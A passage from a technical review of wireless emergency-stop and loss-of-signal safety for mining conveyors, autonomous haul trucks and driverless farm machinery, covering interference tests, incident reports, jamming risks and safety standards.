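The team used the Friis equation to convert the threshold from decibels to distances, which are more useful for deciding where to hang an access point. The equation gives the power that one antenna receives from another in open space, where every tenfold increase in distance adds 20 dB of loss. At a threshold of 40 dB, the controller can therefore be 100 times as far from the worker as the Wi-Fi transmitter is.

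The manufacturer gives the stop button a range of 200 metres. At that range, a 1-watt, 40 MHz Wi-Fi transmitter would have to stay at least 2 metres from the worker. For a 0.1-watt transmitter, the distance is about 70 centimetres. A Wi-Fi device of that power, carried by the worker and transmitting continuously, would be closer than that.

Sunderman and colleagues stress that these distances are illustrations. Their equation also puts the maximum range of the stop link at around 30 kilometres when there is no Wi-Fi. Underground, signal loss depends on the tunnel's size, its bends and the orientation of the antennas. The team compared open space with a smooth concrete tunnel and a typical coal mine in the eastern United States, and noted that some underground places carry signals better than open space and others worse.

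Small differences in signal loss have large effects on the distances. If machinery between the worker and the controller adds 20 dB of loss to the stop link but none to the Wi-Fi path, the 2-metre distance becomes 20 metres. A mine would have to measure its own signal losses before setting any separation rule.

### A stopped conveyor and a running one

The importance of a false stop depends on how the button is used. Sunderman and colleagues considered two hypothetical uses. In one, maintenance workers carry the buttons as a backup to lockout/tagout, in which workers lock a machine's power off and tag the lock so that nobody switches it on. If someone removes the lock by mistake and starts the conveyor, any of the workers can stop it at once.

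A false stop does little harm here because the belt is already stopped. At worst, a poor link might delay the restart after the work is finished. If someone tried to start the conveyor during a loss of signal, the open relay should protect the workers by keeping the belt from moving.

In the other use, people carry the buttons beside a running conveyor. A wired stop may be too far away for an injured worker to reach, so the wireless button is more useful here. The link's reliability also matters more, because each false stop halts production and the sudden stop can damage the conveyor. Frequent false stops also make it more likely that someone will bypass the device.

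C63.27 has three tiers of testing, of which Tier 1 is the most thorough. A guideline for medical devices matches the tiers to levels of risk, but no such guidance exists for machine safety, so the team assigned the tiers themselves. They gave the maintenance backup Tier 3, which consisted of the six combinations at 1 watt. The running conveyor, the riskier use, got Tier 2, which added the four combinations at lower power but no harsher tests. Tier 1 would also have required signals outside the stop button's band.

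### Later tests in the air, in a mine and over 5G

Testing through cables makes the results precise but leaves out the effects of antennas, walls and people. *Coexistence Testing* (Mosleh, Yoza Mitsuishi and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper from the same two institutes, tested a wireless stop against Wi-Fi both through cables and over the air, and found the results consistent. This supports the cable method, but the over-the-air tests took place in an anechoic chamber, whose walls absorb radio waves, so they did not reproduce the reflections in a mine tunnel.

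Other products have shown the same kind of failure. In early NIOSH tests of stop buttons from two vendors, Jacksha found false stops in a 2.4 GHz system exposed to fast data traffic and in a 915 MHz system exposed to a handheld radio that also hopped between frequencies. In a later, undated talk also titled *Coexistence and Safety of Wireless Systems In Mining*, Jacksha describes two more 2.4 GHz systems. Under Wi-Fi interference, a remote-driving system had false stops like the stop button's, and a video system showed broken or black pictures and could lose its link without the user knowing. NIOSH planned to test 915 MHz stop buttons next against a newer kind of Wi-Fi that uses the same band.

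*Exploring the Performance and Reliability of Communication Links Subjected to Electromagnetic Interference* (Zhang, Zhou and Girman, 2025) provides the best evidence on how interference affects a wireless link in a real tunnel. A coal mine in Pennsylvania had reported that a remote controller kept losing contact with a heavy machine, and the researchers suspected a nearby radio system. They imitated the controller's link with two circuit boards in a research mine, sending about 30 messages a second while transmitting interference on a neighbouring channel. They then repeated the test with three people walking about between the boards.

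| Interference power | Messages lost or damaged, tunnel empty | Longest silence, tunnel empty | Messages lost or damaged, people walking | Longest silence, people walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 s | 0.02% | 0.03 s |
| 0.40 µW | 1.3% | 0.2 s | 15.1% | 0.9 s |
| 2.51 µW | 45.4% | 0.5 s | 50.7% | 2 s |

At the highest power, people walking in the tunnel raised the loss rate only from 45% to 51%, but the longest gap between received messages grew almost fourfold. If losses at that rate were independent, the longest run of lost messages in half an hour would have been about 15, but the longest recorded was 59. At 0.40 microwatts, a watchdog with a half-second timeout would have tripped with people walking in the tunnel but not with the tunnel empty. The exact figures won't carry over to a working mine, because the boards only approximate the real controller and three people strolling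 differ from a mining crew. But a test in an empty tunnel could clearly miss most of the false stops.

Zhang and colleagues also mention that magnetic fields from the dust monitors miners wear can completely disable a proximity detection system, which is supposed to stop a machine before it hits someone. Interference has the opposite effect here, because a machine that stops only when it detects a person can keep running if interference prevents detection.

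Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl (2026), in *Converging Safety and Security*, measured the delay that the conveyor study left out, though on a factory safety link rather than a stop button. They sent safety messages over Wi-Fi 6 and a private 5G network in an office with other Wi-Fi networks running. With the strongest security settings, the delay over Wi-Fi averaged 5 milliseconds but reached 77, while the delay over 5G averaged 31 milliseconds and reached 59. A watchdog's timeout has to allow for the worst delay, so a timeout of 65 milliseconds would have caused false stops over Wi-Fi but not over 5G.

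The data are not enough to support Beuster and colleagues' conclusion that 5G may be preferable for safety functions because its delay is bounded. At one message every 50 milliseconds, the 10,000 cycles lasted about eight minutes, which is too short to reveal a delay that occurs once a day. With a half-second timeout, neither network would have caused a false stop in the trial. The choice of network matters most where a machine has to stop within a few hundredths of a second.

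Jacksha and Coder (2026), in *Awareness, misconceptions and management of wireless coexistence in mining*, argue that worries about coexistence need not keep mines from adopting wireless systems. They list common fears, including safety systems that don't work when needed and failures that disrupt production, and say that proactive management can relieve most of them. So far, tests of stop buttons that halt the machine on loss of signal give more reason to fear disrupted production than a button that doesn't work when needed.

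## Autonomous haul trucks that stop when the network fails

Unlike a conveyor, a driverless haul truck can stop where people don't expect it. It stops wherever it loses the mine's radio network, sometimes in the middle of a road. Someone may then have to go out and recover it, and the truck may start moving again while they are beside it.

### What a truck uses the network for

Haul trucks carry ore and waste rock around open-pit mines. At mines with driverless trucks, computers in a control room give each truck its tasks and track every vehicle in the autonomous zone, the part of the mine where trucks may drive themselves. In Komatsu's system, described in Equipment World's *How Komatsu's autonomous haul trucks work*, one program guides the machines and another manages the fleet and tracks locations. Two operators typically watch the screens.

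Each truck works out its position from satellite signals and reports it over the network. Crewed vehicles in the zone carry equipment that does the same. Gaber, El Jazouli and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Haulage Systems in the Mining Industry*, point out that the system needs the exact location of every vehicle to prevent collisions. It also uses these positions to set a truck's speed limit near other equipment. A truck's own obstacle sensors cannot detect a grader coming round the next bend.

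The truck can therefore drive only while it remains in contact with the network. Cisco (2024), which sells networks to mines, says the truck's onboard controls communicate constantly with a safety system in the mine's infrastructure. If that communication breaks off, the emergency stop shuts the vehicle down. Komatsu's trucks also need continuous contact with the central office, according to *Rajant Achieves Certification for Komatsu's AHS*, a network supplier's press release in Industry Today.

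DARPA could let its tunnel robots keep operating without a signal because no people were on the course during a run. A haul truck can carry up to 400 tons of ore, and it shares its roads with people in graders, water trucks and pickups. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the Department of Mines and Petroleum, advises mines to keep driverless operation at least as safe as crewed operation, even when communications fail. Courts may use the code as evidence of what is known about a hazard. The obvious way to follow its advice is to stop the trucks when the network fails.

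The network is hard to keep running because the mine keeps changing shape. Cisco points out that digging moves the edges of the pit and piles up earth, which alters how radio signals travel. The trucks also switch between base stations as they move, and a slow switch counts towards the timeout just as a fault does. The Department of Mines and Petroleum lists the switching time among the things a mine should consider.

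Neither Cisco nor Caterpillar, a large maker of driverless trucks, gives the length of the timeout in its public product literature. A truck travelling at 40 km/h covers about 11 metres a second, so a five-second timeout would let it travel about 56 metres before it began to brake.

### A handheld stop that waits for a command

People on foot need to be able to stop a truck without going through the control room. Caterpillar's product page *Safely boosting your bottom line* describes an "A-Stop" device that everyone entering the autonomous zone carries. In the early version described in Caterpillar's *Autonomous Stop (A-Stop) System for Autonomous Hauling* (2012), pressing the button broadcasts a stop signal at 919 MHz, and every autonomous truck within about 300 metres immediately begins a controlled stop. The product page gives the current range as more than 180 metres, which a truck travelling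 at 40 km/h covers in 16 seconds.

The A-Stop is a commanded stop. It uses a radio link separate from the mine's network and works even when the control system cannot reach the truck.

Two receivers inside the truck each send it a heartbeat signal over separate wiring until a stop command arrives. Presumably the truck stops if these signals cease, although the manual is not explicit about this. The truck also tests the system periodically, including the antenna, and reports any failure to the control room.

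These heartbeats don't protect the radio link between the worker and the truck. The handset uses one fixed frequency, 919 MHz, so someone jamming only a narrow band could block the handheld stop while the trucks kept driving. A worker can check the link by holding down a test button for two seconds, which makes every truck that receives the message sound its horn. This is useful before walking towards a truck, but it only proves that the link worked at that moment.

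A heartbeat from every handset would remove this weakness but would probably make the fleet unworkable. Trucks pass in and out of range of people all day, and each time a truck lost a handset's signal, it would have to stop or confirm that the person was no longer nearby.

The two stops back each other up. If a jammer blocks only the handsets, the control room can still stop the trucks over the network, as long as the person in danger can reach it by voice radio. If the jammer also blocks the network, the trucks stop by themselves.

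The truck records which handsets sent an A-Stop and stays halted until each of them has sent a clear message. It does not then resume its old task, and someone in the control room has to assign it a new one.

### How one silent vehicle stops others

A vehicle that loses contact is also a problem for nearby vehicles, because the system can no longer track its location. Cisco calls the result a "daisy-chain effect" and warns that one vehicle's missing location data may force every vehicle in the autonomous zone to shut down. Gaber and colleagues make the stronger claim that a communication failure on a single piece of equipment stops the whole fleet.

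The effect can spread so far because the area where an out-of-contact vehicle might be grows with time. A vehicle that last reported its position t seconds ago, and can travel at v metres a second, may now be anywhere within v × t metres of that position. For a pickup that can do 60 km/h, the radius is 167 metres after ten seconds and a kilometre after a minute. The safe area soon disappears unless the system limits this growth, which it could do by assuming that vehicles keep to roads or by requiring drivers to stop when they lose contact.

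Manufacturers handle this with a "safety bubble", the term Western Australia's mining regulator uses for an area around a vehicle that driverless trucks must keep out of. The best public account of one in operation is *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from the Department of Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety (DMIRS). It describes two trucks that stopped because nearby vehicles had lost contact. DMIRS does not report that the whole fleet stopped, so the incident is evidence that stoppages can spread locally, but it does not prove the stronger claim made by Gaber and colleagues.

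Fleet availability depends on how many trucks stop when one vehicle goes silent. Suppose a mine has 100 vehicles, and each independently goes silent for longer than the timeout once every 100 days. If each silence stops the whole fleet, the fleet stops about once a day. If each silence stops only five nearby trucks, about five trucks stop each day and the others keep working.

The spread also extends a jammer's reach. An attacker who jammed one crewed pickup near the edge of the mine could stop trucks whose own links still worked, including some beyond the jammer's range. Nobody appears to have tested this on a real fleet, but it follows from any design that holds trucks back from a vehicle it has lost track of.

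### The trucks in Incident Report 286

The incident began when a trailer providing wireless coverage for the driverless trucks failed. This reduced coverage, and two trucks stopped. Staff assumed both had lost contact and sent two operators to board them and drive them manually.

Staff also believed that none of the driverless trucks in the area could resume by itself, so someone gave instructions to deactivate the vehicles there. DMIRS does not define "deactivate", but it apparently means removing a vehicle from the system's picture of the mine, which also removes its bubble.

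| Event | What staff believed | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Two trucks stop | The trucks had lost contact | The trucks were in contact and had stopped because nearby vehicles were not |
| Operators go to recover them | The trucks could not resume by themselves | Each truck still had its last command and was waiting for the way to clear |
| Staff deactivate the silent vehicles | No driverless truck could move as a result | The last deactivation removed the bubble that was holding the trucks |

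The last deactivation came as the operators were moving to board. Both trucks resumed their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward. One operator got into the cab and took control. The other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

The loss-of-signal stop had worked as intended up to this point. The trucks did not drive into an area where the system had lost track of vehicles, and they moved only after staff had, in effect, told the system that the area was clear. The danger came from restarting the trucks after the stop had drawn two people towards them.

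### A stopped truck and a suspended truck

DMIRS attributes the near miss partly to the trucks' operating mode. They were in "exception" mode, in which a truck stands still while something prevents it from continuing, then drives on. They were not "suspended", which DMIRS treats as necessary before anyone approaches a truck. A suspended truck presumably stays put until somebody deliberately releases it, although the report does not describe the release procedure.

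From the outside, both trucks are standing still. Indicator lights show the mode, but the operators did not look at them, and the trucks did not detect that a person was about to board. The horn was the last protection, and it gave the operators only moments to react.

The Department of Mines and Petroleum's code defines a safe state as a condition in which a hazardous event is unlikely "if autonomous activity continues". A stationary truck that may drive off without warning the control room does not meet that definition once people are beside it, which helps explain why stopping was not enough. The code, published six years before the incident, also lists approaching a failed machine and restarting one remotely without a view of the scene as risks to assess.

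The IEC's rule for handheld controls, that a restored link must never restart anything hazardous by itself, would have prevented this kind of movement. But trucks pause for other vehicles all the time, and if a strict version of the rule required a manual reset after every pause, the mine would lose much of the benefit of automation. It makes more sense to let trucks resume automatically from ordinary pauses and require people to suspend a truck before they approach it.

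The A-Stop is one possible way to do this. On a Caterpillar fleet, an operator who pressed the button before approaching the truck would have put it into a stop that only a clear message and a new assignment could end. The button would have worked even with the network down. DMIRS names neither the mine nor the manufacturer and does not say whether the operators carried such a device.

DMIRS also lists previous communication problems as a contributory cause, because they "may have desensitised the operators to potential hazards". The report gives no interviews or counts of earlier stops to support this. The explanation is still plausible, because people who had recovered many trucks whose links really had failed would have little reason to suspect that these two were different.

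Other contributory causes were the network's limited redundancy and the ability of staff to override functions intended as critical safety controls. DMIRS tells mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and to make those states recognisable in the field. Mines must also assess the risks before letting anyone override a safety control. DMIRS asks them to consider moving stranded trucks by driving them remotely or having them follow another vehicle, so that nobody has to board them.

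A more reliable network would mean fewer recoveries, but making the suspended state obvious seems more important. Even a very good network will sometimes fail, and staff get less practice handling failures when they are rarer.

### When contact returns

A driverless truck can be dangerous when its network connection returns, as well as when it is deactivated. Australia's Mining Monthly reports that communication at a Queensland coal mine came back while a worker was returning to the cab of an excavator. A driverless Caterpillar truck already in position began reversing towards the excavator. The worker could not move the boom away in time, and the truck hit it and damaged a hydraulic cylinder, but nobody was hurt.

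The inspectorate advised reviewing start-up procedures after communication outages. Mines usually separate driverless machines from crewed ones, but a person still has to operate the excavator that loads the trucks. That person is therefore close to a truck whenever an outage interrupts loading.

Jamming could produce the same situation. An attacker who transmits for a few minutes would stop the trucks and draw people out to them. When the transmission ends, the trucks could regain contact and move, possibly without the attacker or the control room knowing that anyone was standing there. The risk depends on whether a truck that has lost its own link resumes automatically. The trucks in Incident Report 286 resumed by themselves, but their own links had never failed.

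The NSW Resources Regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020) stresses that people still enter autonomous zones to inspect machines, repair them and maintain roads. The regulator regards one death as the maximum reasonable consequence if a person unintentionally encounters an operating machine, and more than one if a group is present. It advises mines to assess how people will approach a machine to recover it, as well as the stop systems, communications and cybersecurity.

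Research on mine automation often discusses human error during such encounters. In *Assessing Situation Awareness In Automated Mining Systems To Improve Safety And Productivity*, Codoceo-Contreras, Hassall and Lynas linked incidents involving driverless trucks and drills, reported in Australia between 2010 and 2021, to communication failures, excessive trust in the system, and people losing track of what the machines were doing. The Sustainable Minerals Institute's *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024) also lists accidental mode changes as a way automated mining can fail. The Institute still expects automation to improve safety overall, which is reasonable because people only occasionally need to be near a driverless truck, while a crewed truck carries a driver all day.

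### The collision at Christmas Creek

In 2019 a driverless truck hit another at Christmas Creek, a Fortescue Metals Group iron ore mine in Western Australia. AMSJ's *Autonomous truck incident FMG* reports that the first truck was reversing slowly and the other was parked. Fortescue confirmed this and said that no people or crewed vehicles were involved.

The cause is much less certain. AMSJ, citing the newspaper *The West Australian*, reports a belief that a Wi-Fi dropout may have preceded the collision. *Not so autonomous*, an article on Mining.com, also reports the dropout as a belief, but names no source. Fortescue's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, said that the collision was not the result of any failure of the autonomous system and that the company's driverless trucks had travelled more than 24.7 million kilometres safely since 2012.

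Fortescue's denial could be true even if the network dropped out, if the company counts the radio network as separate from the autonomous system. That distinction may help decide which supplier is responsible, but a truck that needs the network to locate other vehicles cannot drive safely with its onboard system alone.

Two readers who commented on AMSJ's article argued that the moving truck must have been in contact with the network when it collided. They claimed that Caterpillar's trucks stop after a set time without a network, and they suspected the truck's sensors or the mine's procedures instead. Nobody has verified their account, and it leaves out how far a truck can travel before the timeout ends. A truck reversing at 2 metres a second with a five-second timeout would travel 10 metres after losing contact, which is easily enough to hit a truck parked behind it.

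Other possible explanations are outdated information about the parked truck and a fault unrelated to the network. In each case, one would still expect the reversing truck's sensors to detect something as large as another haul truck, so a dropout alone probably does not explain the collision.

Both articles appeared within days, before Fortescue had finished its investigation. DMIRS said it would review the company's internal report before deciding whether to take further action. The Christmas Creek incident is therefore weak evidence about whether losing a network makes driverless trucks collide. Incident Report 286 is more informative because the regulator established the order of events.

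### Could someone stop a mine with forged Wi-Fi messages?

Gaber and colleagues argue that driverless haulage is vulnerable to forged Wi-Fi disconnection messages, which drop a device from the network without jamming its signal. Their work is a literature survey and includes no experiment on a truck or a mine's network. They base the claim about haulage on a 2019 talk by Labbe, who was working on security standards for driverless mining.

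The argument is that mines connect their trucks by Wi-Fi, which attackers can disrupt with forged disconnection messages. Trucks need continuous contact, so a disconnected truck stops, and one stopped truck halts the fleet.

The need for continuous contact is well supported by suppliers and by DMIRS's description of trucks following a protocol for lost communications. The other steps have weaker support. Gaber and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, driverless mines rely entirely on Wi-Fi. But Mining Digital (2021) reported a month later that more than half of Komatsu's production sites in the Americas and Australia were running on LTE, the technology used in 4G phone networks. Forged Wi-Fi disconnections would not affect those links.

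Where mines do use Wi-Fi, the attack's outcome depends on security settings and timeouts, and Gaber and colleagues report neither. The attack is plausible, especially against older equipment, but they have not shown that it stops a haul truck.

The paper recommends that mines consider LTE and 5G. Switching would remove one cheap attack, but the paper acknowledges that these networks can also be jammed.

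Gaber and colleagues also conclude that weak cybersecurity threatens lives. Their survey offers little support for this conclusion when an attack only cuts the link, because the truck is expected to stop. The near miss in Incident Report 286 is a better reason for concern because it shows how stationary trucks can endanger the people who come to fetch them.

Forged commands and false positions are more directly dangerous than jamming. Labbe (2022) warns in a set of presentation slides that the protocols directing driverless trucks use neither encryption nor authentication. If that is right, an attacker who got into the network might be able to send a truck somewhere, which jamming cannot do. Labbe recommends dividing the network into separate zones so that outsiders cannot easily reach the trucks' controls. Gaber and colleagues warn that false satellite signals could lead trucks off course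 and into collisions, but they call for studying more real cases before judging the effect on mines.

### No confirmed case of deliberate jamming

Gaber and colleagues describe no real attack on a mine's haulage network, and the Western Australian and New South Wales guidelines mention no confirmed case of deliberate jamming. DMIRS attributes the stops in Incident Report 286 to a failed trailer. Nothing in the reports of a dropout at Christmas Creek suggests that anyone caused it on purpose.

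This absence is only modestly reassuring, because a jammed truck looks much like one with an ordinary network fault. Reporting rules are also unlikely to reveal such cases. In the Department of Mines and Petroleum's examples, mines must report a truck that fails to stop or moves without a command, but need not report one that fails to start moving. If a short attack stopped some trucks and hurt nobody, the mine could record it in a maintenance log as poor coverage.

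Mines are also hard to attack in some ways. Many are remote, and an attacker would have to get close to the pit or use a powerful transmitter, which is easier to trace. To tell an attack from a fault, a mine's operator would have to record the radio noise around its base stations and compare it with the times when trucks lost contact.

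## Driverless tractors and field robots

Driverless tractors usually have fewer people around them than haul trucks do, but their radio links are often worse. A mine can put its own base stations around one pit, while a farm's fields may be kilometres from the operator, who often has to rely on local mobile coverage. Hills and rows of trees planted as windbreaks block the signal in the same places on every pass. A tractor moving at 1.75 metres a second needs more than 11 seconds to cross a 20-metre patch without signal, and a timeout that long would be too long to protect anyone in its path.

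Long distances also make a false stop more disruptive, because somebody may have to drive out to the machine. In an empty field, a tractor that keeps working through a brief loss of signal endangers few people, which is an argument for letting it continue. But nobody clears a farm of people the way DARPA cleared its tunnels, and a tractor moving between fields meets pedestrians and other vehicles.

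Ishibashi, Tsubaki and colleagues (2022) point out in *Experiment of Integrated Technologies in Robotics, Network, and Computing for Smart Agriculture* that one person supervising several machines may overlook an obstacle. This risk strengthens the case for an automatic stop, but false stops are also a greater burden when one person has to deal with all of them.

### A tractor that stops when its video link degrades

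In 2021, commercial farm robots in Japan could work without a driver only within sight of an operator. Ishibashi and colleagues, from the telecoms company NTT and Hokkaido University, wanted to remove that restriction. They ran a Kubota tractor on the university's farm and on a farm road in the city of Iwamizawa, and monitored it from sites that included an NTT office near Tokyo, more than 800 kilometres away. The tractor used commercial 4G and 5G as well as local wireless networks, so its range depended on coverage rather than distance from the operator.

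The operator watches live video and can stop the tractor. Software at the remote site also searches the video for people and stops the tractor if it finds one less than 8 metres ahead. Both protections depend on the video. A laser scanner on the tractor needs no network, but it stops the tractor only when something is within 4 metres. If the video fails, nothing protects a person between 4 and 8 metres ahead, so the team added a monitor that checks the link.

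Network equipment sends test messages in groups of five, 10 milliseconds apart, and counts those that get no answer within 150 milliseconds. If every group over one second loses more than 20% of its messages, a monitor sends the tractor a stop signal. When the link improves, the monitor withdraws the signal, but the tractor stays where it is until a human operator sends "Go". This matches the IEC's rule that a restored link must not restart anything hazardous.

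The team calculated the permitted delay from the 4-metre gap in protection. Allowing a metre for braking leaves 3 metres, which the tractor covers in 1.71 seconds at the test's top speed of 1.75 metres a second. The stop signal can take 0.3 seconds to pass through the tractor's computers, so the monitor has 1.41 seconds to reach its decision.

In a test, Ishibashi and colleagues made a network node discard 30% of the messages. The video froze, and the monitor sent its stop signal 1.27 seconds after the first bad report. The tractor did not stop before the losses began, and after they ended it waited for the operator's "Go".

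The 1.27 seconds does not cover the whole delay. Some groups arrived without any loss just after the fault began, and each one postponed the decision. This is likely to happen often with only five messages in a group. If the link loses 30% of its messages independently, about 17% of groups arrive intact. If a second contains five groups, there is about a 60% chance that at least one arrives intact. The tractor could therefore drive on for several seconds with a link too poor for video. A jammer that spoiled a third of the messages might be more dangerous here than one that spoiled them all, since it could deprive the supervisor of usable video without promptly triggering the stop.

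Ishibashi and colleagues also don't say which end of the radio link the monitor runs on. If it runs on the tractor, it would act as a watchdog and could stop the machine after a complete loss of signal. If it runs at the remote end, its stop signal would have to cross the link that had just failed, as in the early version of the robotic trash barrels. The test doesn't show which end it was on because 70% of the messages still got through.

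### Changing networks before the signal fails

The same team tried to avoid unnecessary stops by switching networks early. They measured data speeds along the route in advance and trained software to predict the data speed at each location. During the drive, the software used the tractor's position and speed to estimate where the tractor would be next and chose a network for that area.

A windbreak blocked the local network partway along the Iwamizawa route. The software switched the tractor to the commercial mobile network before the tractor reached that point. The switch caused no significant change in message loss or delay, and the video continued smoothly.

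The predictions were typically off by 7.4 megabits a second on the mobile network, compared with 0.93 on the local one. The team required 1.5 for its video, so the software could choose a mobile connection that turned out to be too slow. The software also cannot anticipate a jammer, because it learns where trees and buildings usually block the signal. A second network still helps because the equipment can switch to it when the first disconnects, so an attacker would have to block both.

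### What a 12% loss would mean for a stop

Where mobile coverage is too poor, a farm can set up its own long-range radio. In *Internet of robotic things with a local LoRa network*, Shamshiri and colleagues describe using LoRa, the slow radio technology also used by the Athena rescue robot, to supervise a robot in berry orchards from 300 to 3,000 metres away. The robot navigated by GPS, and the operator used a virtual copy of it to help with difficult manoeuvres such as turning at the end of a row. The link ran through two sets of transmitters and repeaters and lost an average of 12% of its messages at about 2,300 metres, depending on the surroundings.

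The trial tested guidance rather than an emergency stop. The false-stop formula roughly estimates how a loss-of-signal stop would behave on such a link if heartbeats were lost independently. The heartbeat rates and timeouts below are assumptions, and the distances are for a machine moving at 1.75 metres a second.

| Heartbeats | Timeout | Average time between false stops | Travel before braking |
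|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a second | 0.5 s | 76 minutes | 0.9 m |
| 1 a second | 3 s | 11 minutes | 5.3 m |
| 1 a second | 5 s | 13 hours | 8.8 m |
| 1 a second | 10 s | 58 years | 17.5 m |

One heartbeat a second is probably more realistic than ten for LoRa at this distance, because LoRa achieves its long range by sending data slowly. The farmer would then have to choose between frequent false stops and a machine that travels several metres before it reacts.

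All these figures would be worse if the losses came in bursts. If the robot lost contact for 12 seconds in every 100, perhaps behind the same trees on each row, the average loss would still be 12%, but all the watchdogs in the table would stop it once every 100 seconds.

### Heartbeats that arrive late

Mobile networks can also deliver messages too late to be of much use. In *5G on the Farm*, Zhivkov, Sklar and colleagues (2023) compared 4G, a private 5G network and Wi-Fi 6 at several spots in a vegetable polytunnel and a walled garden. They sent video from one or four colour cameras, or from one camera that also measured depth.

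| Network | Average delays, polytunnel | Average delays, walled garden | Longest delay at either site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi 6 | 1–4 ms | 1–16 ms | 48 ms |
| 5G | 16–64 ms | 23–2,390 ms | 2,697 ms |
| 4G | 95–1,851 ms | 187–964 ms | 2,617 ms |

The 5G network was fast in the polytunnel but often slower than 4G in the walled garden, so the type of network is a poor guide to whether it suits a stop link. Wi-Fi 6 had by far the shortest delays, but its range is smaller. Video probably caused much of the delay on the other two networks by filling the connection from the robot. A one-way heartbeat from the operator to the robot might avoid this congestion, but a two-way exchange also has to use the connection from the robot. A two-way system that rejected replies older than 0.2 seconds would stop the robot constantly at some of these spots. Giving heartbeats priority over video, or sending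 them over a separate radio, would help.

Zhivkov and colleagues also simulated a robot that drives at 3 metres a second and exchanges messages with its operator every metre. At two spots in the polytunnel, 4G was too slow for this exchange. Over 30 metres, the lag grew to 3.4 seconds at one spot and 8.1 seconds at the other.

A simple watchdog could miss this kind of delay. At the slower spot, each exchange took about 0.6 seconds, so a robot whose heartbeats queued in the same way would still receive one well within a one-second timeout. But that heartbeat could be eight seconds old. If the operator then ended the heartbeats by pressing the stop button, the robot could keep receiving old ones for another eight seconds and travel 24 metres. A two-way exchange that rejects old replies would prevent this.

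Video delay also makes a remote person or computer slower to stop the machine. In *Latency characterization in real-time robot supervision via network camera system*, Nguyen and Chosa (2026) measured the delay when a computer supervised a small farm robot through a network camera. The total was between 1.1 and 2.5 seconds, even on a stable Wi-Fi network with a strong signal, and about 89% of it arose before the image reached the computer. Nguyen and Chosa consider this acceptable for jobs such as mowing weeds, which don't need centimetre precision. But a tractor moving at 1.75 metres a second would travel 1.8 to 4.3 metres in that time, so remote supervision can't replace obstacle sensors on the machine.

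### Losing satellite positioning

A tractor can also stop because it can't determine its position, even when its stop link is working. Ordinary satellite positioning is accurate to a few metres, which is too coarse for driving between crop rows. Many driverless tractors therefore use real-time kinematic positioning (RTK), in which a base station at a known location supplies corrections that reduce the error to a few centimetres. Ishibashi and colleagues warn that these corrections are not available everywhere and that errors in the satellite signals can send a tractor the wrong way.

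Loss of the stop link and loss of position need different remedies. A tractor that loses its stop link can still track its position, but nobody can stop it remotely. One that loses its position may still respond to every command, but it could drive over the crop or off the road. Extra radios and a longer heartbeat timeout reduce stops caused by a lost link but don't help with lost position. A farm that records both failures as "lost signal" may therefore spend money on the wrong repair.

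Positioning and communication can also fail together. If RTK corrections arrive over the same mobile network as the heartbeats, one outage or jammer can cut off both. The Hokkaido software needs the tractor's position to predict which network will work next, so a positioning failure could lead to a communication failure soon after.

Ishibashi and colleagues tested a camera as a backup for positioning. Software found the edges of the road and calculated how far the tractor was from the centre. On a dirt road, the tractor steered itself with an error below 10 centimetres after correcting an initial offset of about 40 centimetres. With RTK, the error was below 5 centimetres.

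On a paved road, the team only analysed video from a tractor with a human driver. The error was within 20 centimetres on average but reached 1.2 metres, possibly because of lighting and reflections. The camera could plausibly keep a tractor moving along a dirt track during an outage, but it is less clearly useful on pavement. The method also depends on visible road edges, which an open field doesn't have.

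### What the farm standards cover

The main international standard is ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), the first of four parts of ISO 18497. It gives general principles for designing partly automated and autonomous farm machinery and leaves detailed requirements to standards for particular machines. It excludes operation on public roads. It has no clause devoted to communication, so a lost link would most naturally fall under its clauses on monitoring and on faults and failures.

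Earlier versions of the standard show that it was meant to settle little about radio. The project description for the previous edition excluded wireless communication technologies (reproduced in ISO, 2019). The draft of the present edition defines an "enabled state" in which a machine may perform autonomous functions once it receives "a valid command or signal" (ISO, 2022). Either a single start command or a continuing heartbeat signal would satisfy that definition.

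Australia has a voluntary guide, the *Code of Practice Agricultural Mobile Field Machinery with Autonomous Functions in Australia* (2021). Harper Adams University's *Code of Practice for autonomous crop equipment planned* says it was based on Western Australia's 2015 code for mines, which gives advice on communication failures, but the farm code may not give the same advice. While in preparation, the farm code covered only work in fields and on farms. It suggested reporting incidents to the equipment dealer, who would tell the manufacturer, while agencies would hear about incidents that affected health, safety or the environment. Manufacturers would therefore probably know much more than regulators about harmless false stops.

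ARRNet's *UGV* (2025), a British test procedure from a network of researchers working on the regulation of farm robots, requires a demonstration that the robot responds to an emergency-stop command. The robot must also respond to each ordinary command within a second and stop within half a metre when travelling at half a metre a second. It has to pass three times in a row. The procedure does not require the tester to switch off the transmitter, which would take a few minutes, so a robot that keeps driving after losing its signal could pass.

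### Lost hours or a moving machine

The harm from a false stop depends mainly on how long the machine then stands idle. Suppose a farm has 120 working hours to plant, and a tractor stops falsely after every 76 minutes of work, as in the first row of the LoRa table. If the supervisor can check the video and restart it in two minutes, the tractor loses about 3 of the 120 hours. If someone has to drive out and each recovery takes half an hour, it loses about 34 hours. One person could not keep up with those trips for six such tractors.

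Remote restarting therefore saves far more time than a modest improvement in the radio link. It is also safer than letting the tractor resume by itself, if the supervisor can see the area around it. But it doesn't work during continuous jamming, because the attacker also blocks the video and the "Go" signal. The farmer then has to send a driver or wait, and a few days of interference could cost much more at planting time than in winter.

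A tractor that keeps working when the signal is lost avoids these losses, and its own sensors reduce the risk. The Hokkaido tractor would still stop for anyone its laser scanner detected within 4 metres, and the team allows only 1 metre for braking. But the scanner could fail or miss someone, such as a person lying in the crop, when nobody can intervene. Slowing down while the signal is lost would reduce the harm and give people more time to move away. The Hokkaido tractor already slows to 0.5 metres a second when its camera software detects somebody 8 to 12 metres ahead, and the same limit could apply when the link starts to fail.

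For a heavy tractor near a road or farmyard, stopping whenever it loses the emergency-stop signal is worth many hours of downtime. A 10-kilogram mowing robot in a fenced orchard could reasonably finish its row at low speed and wait at the end, where the signal may be better and a person can reach it easily.

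## Automated guided vehicles in factories

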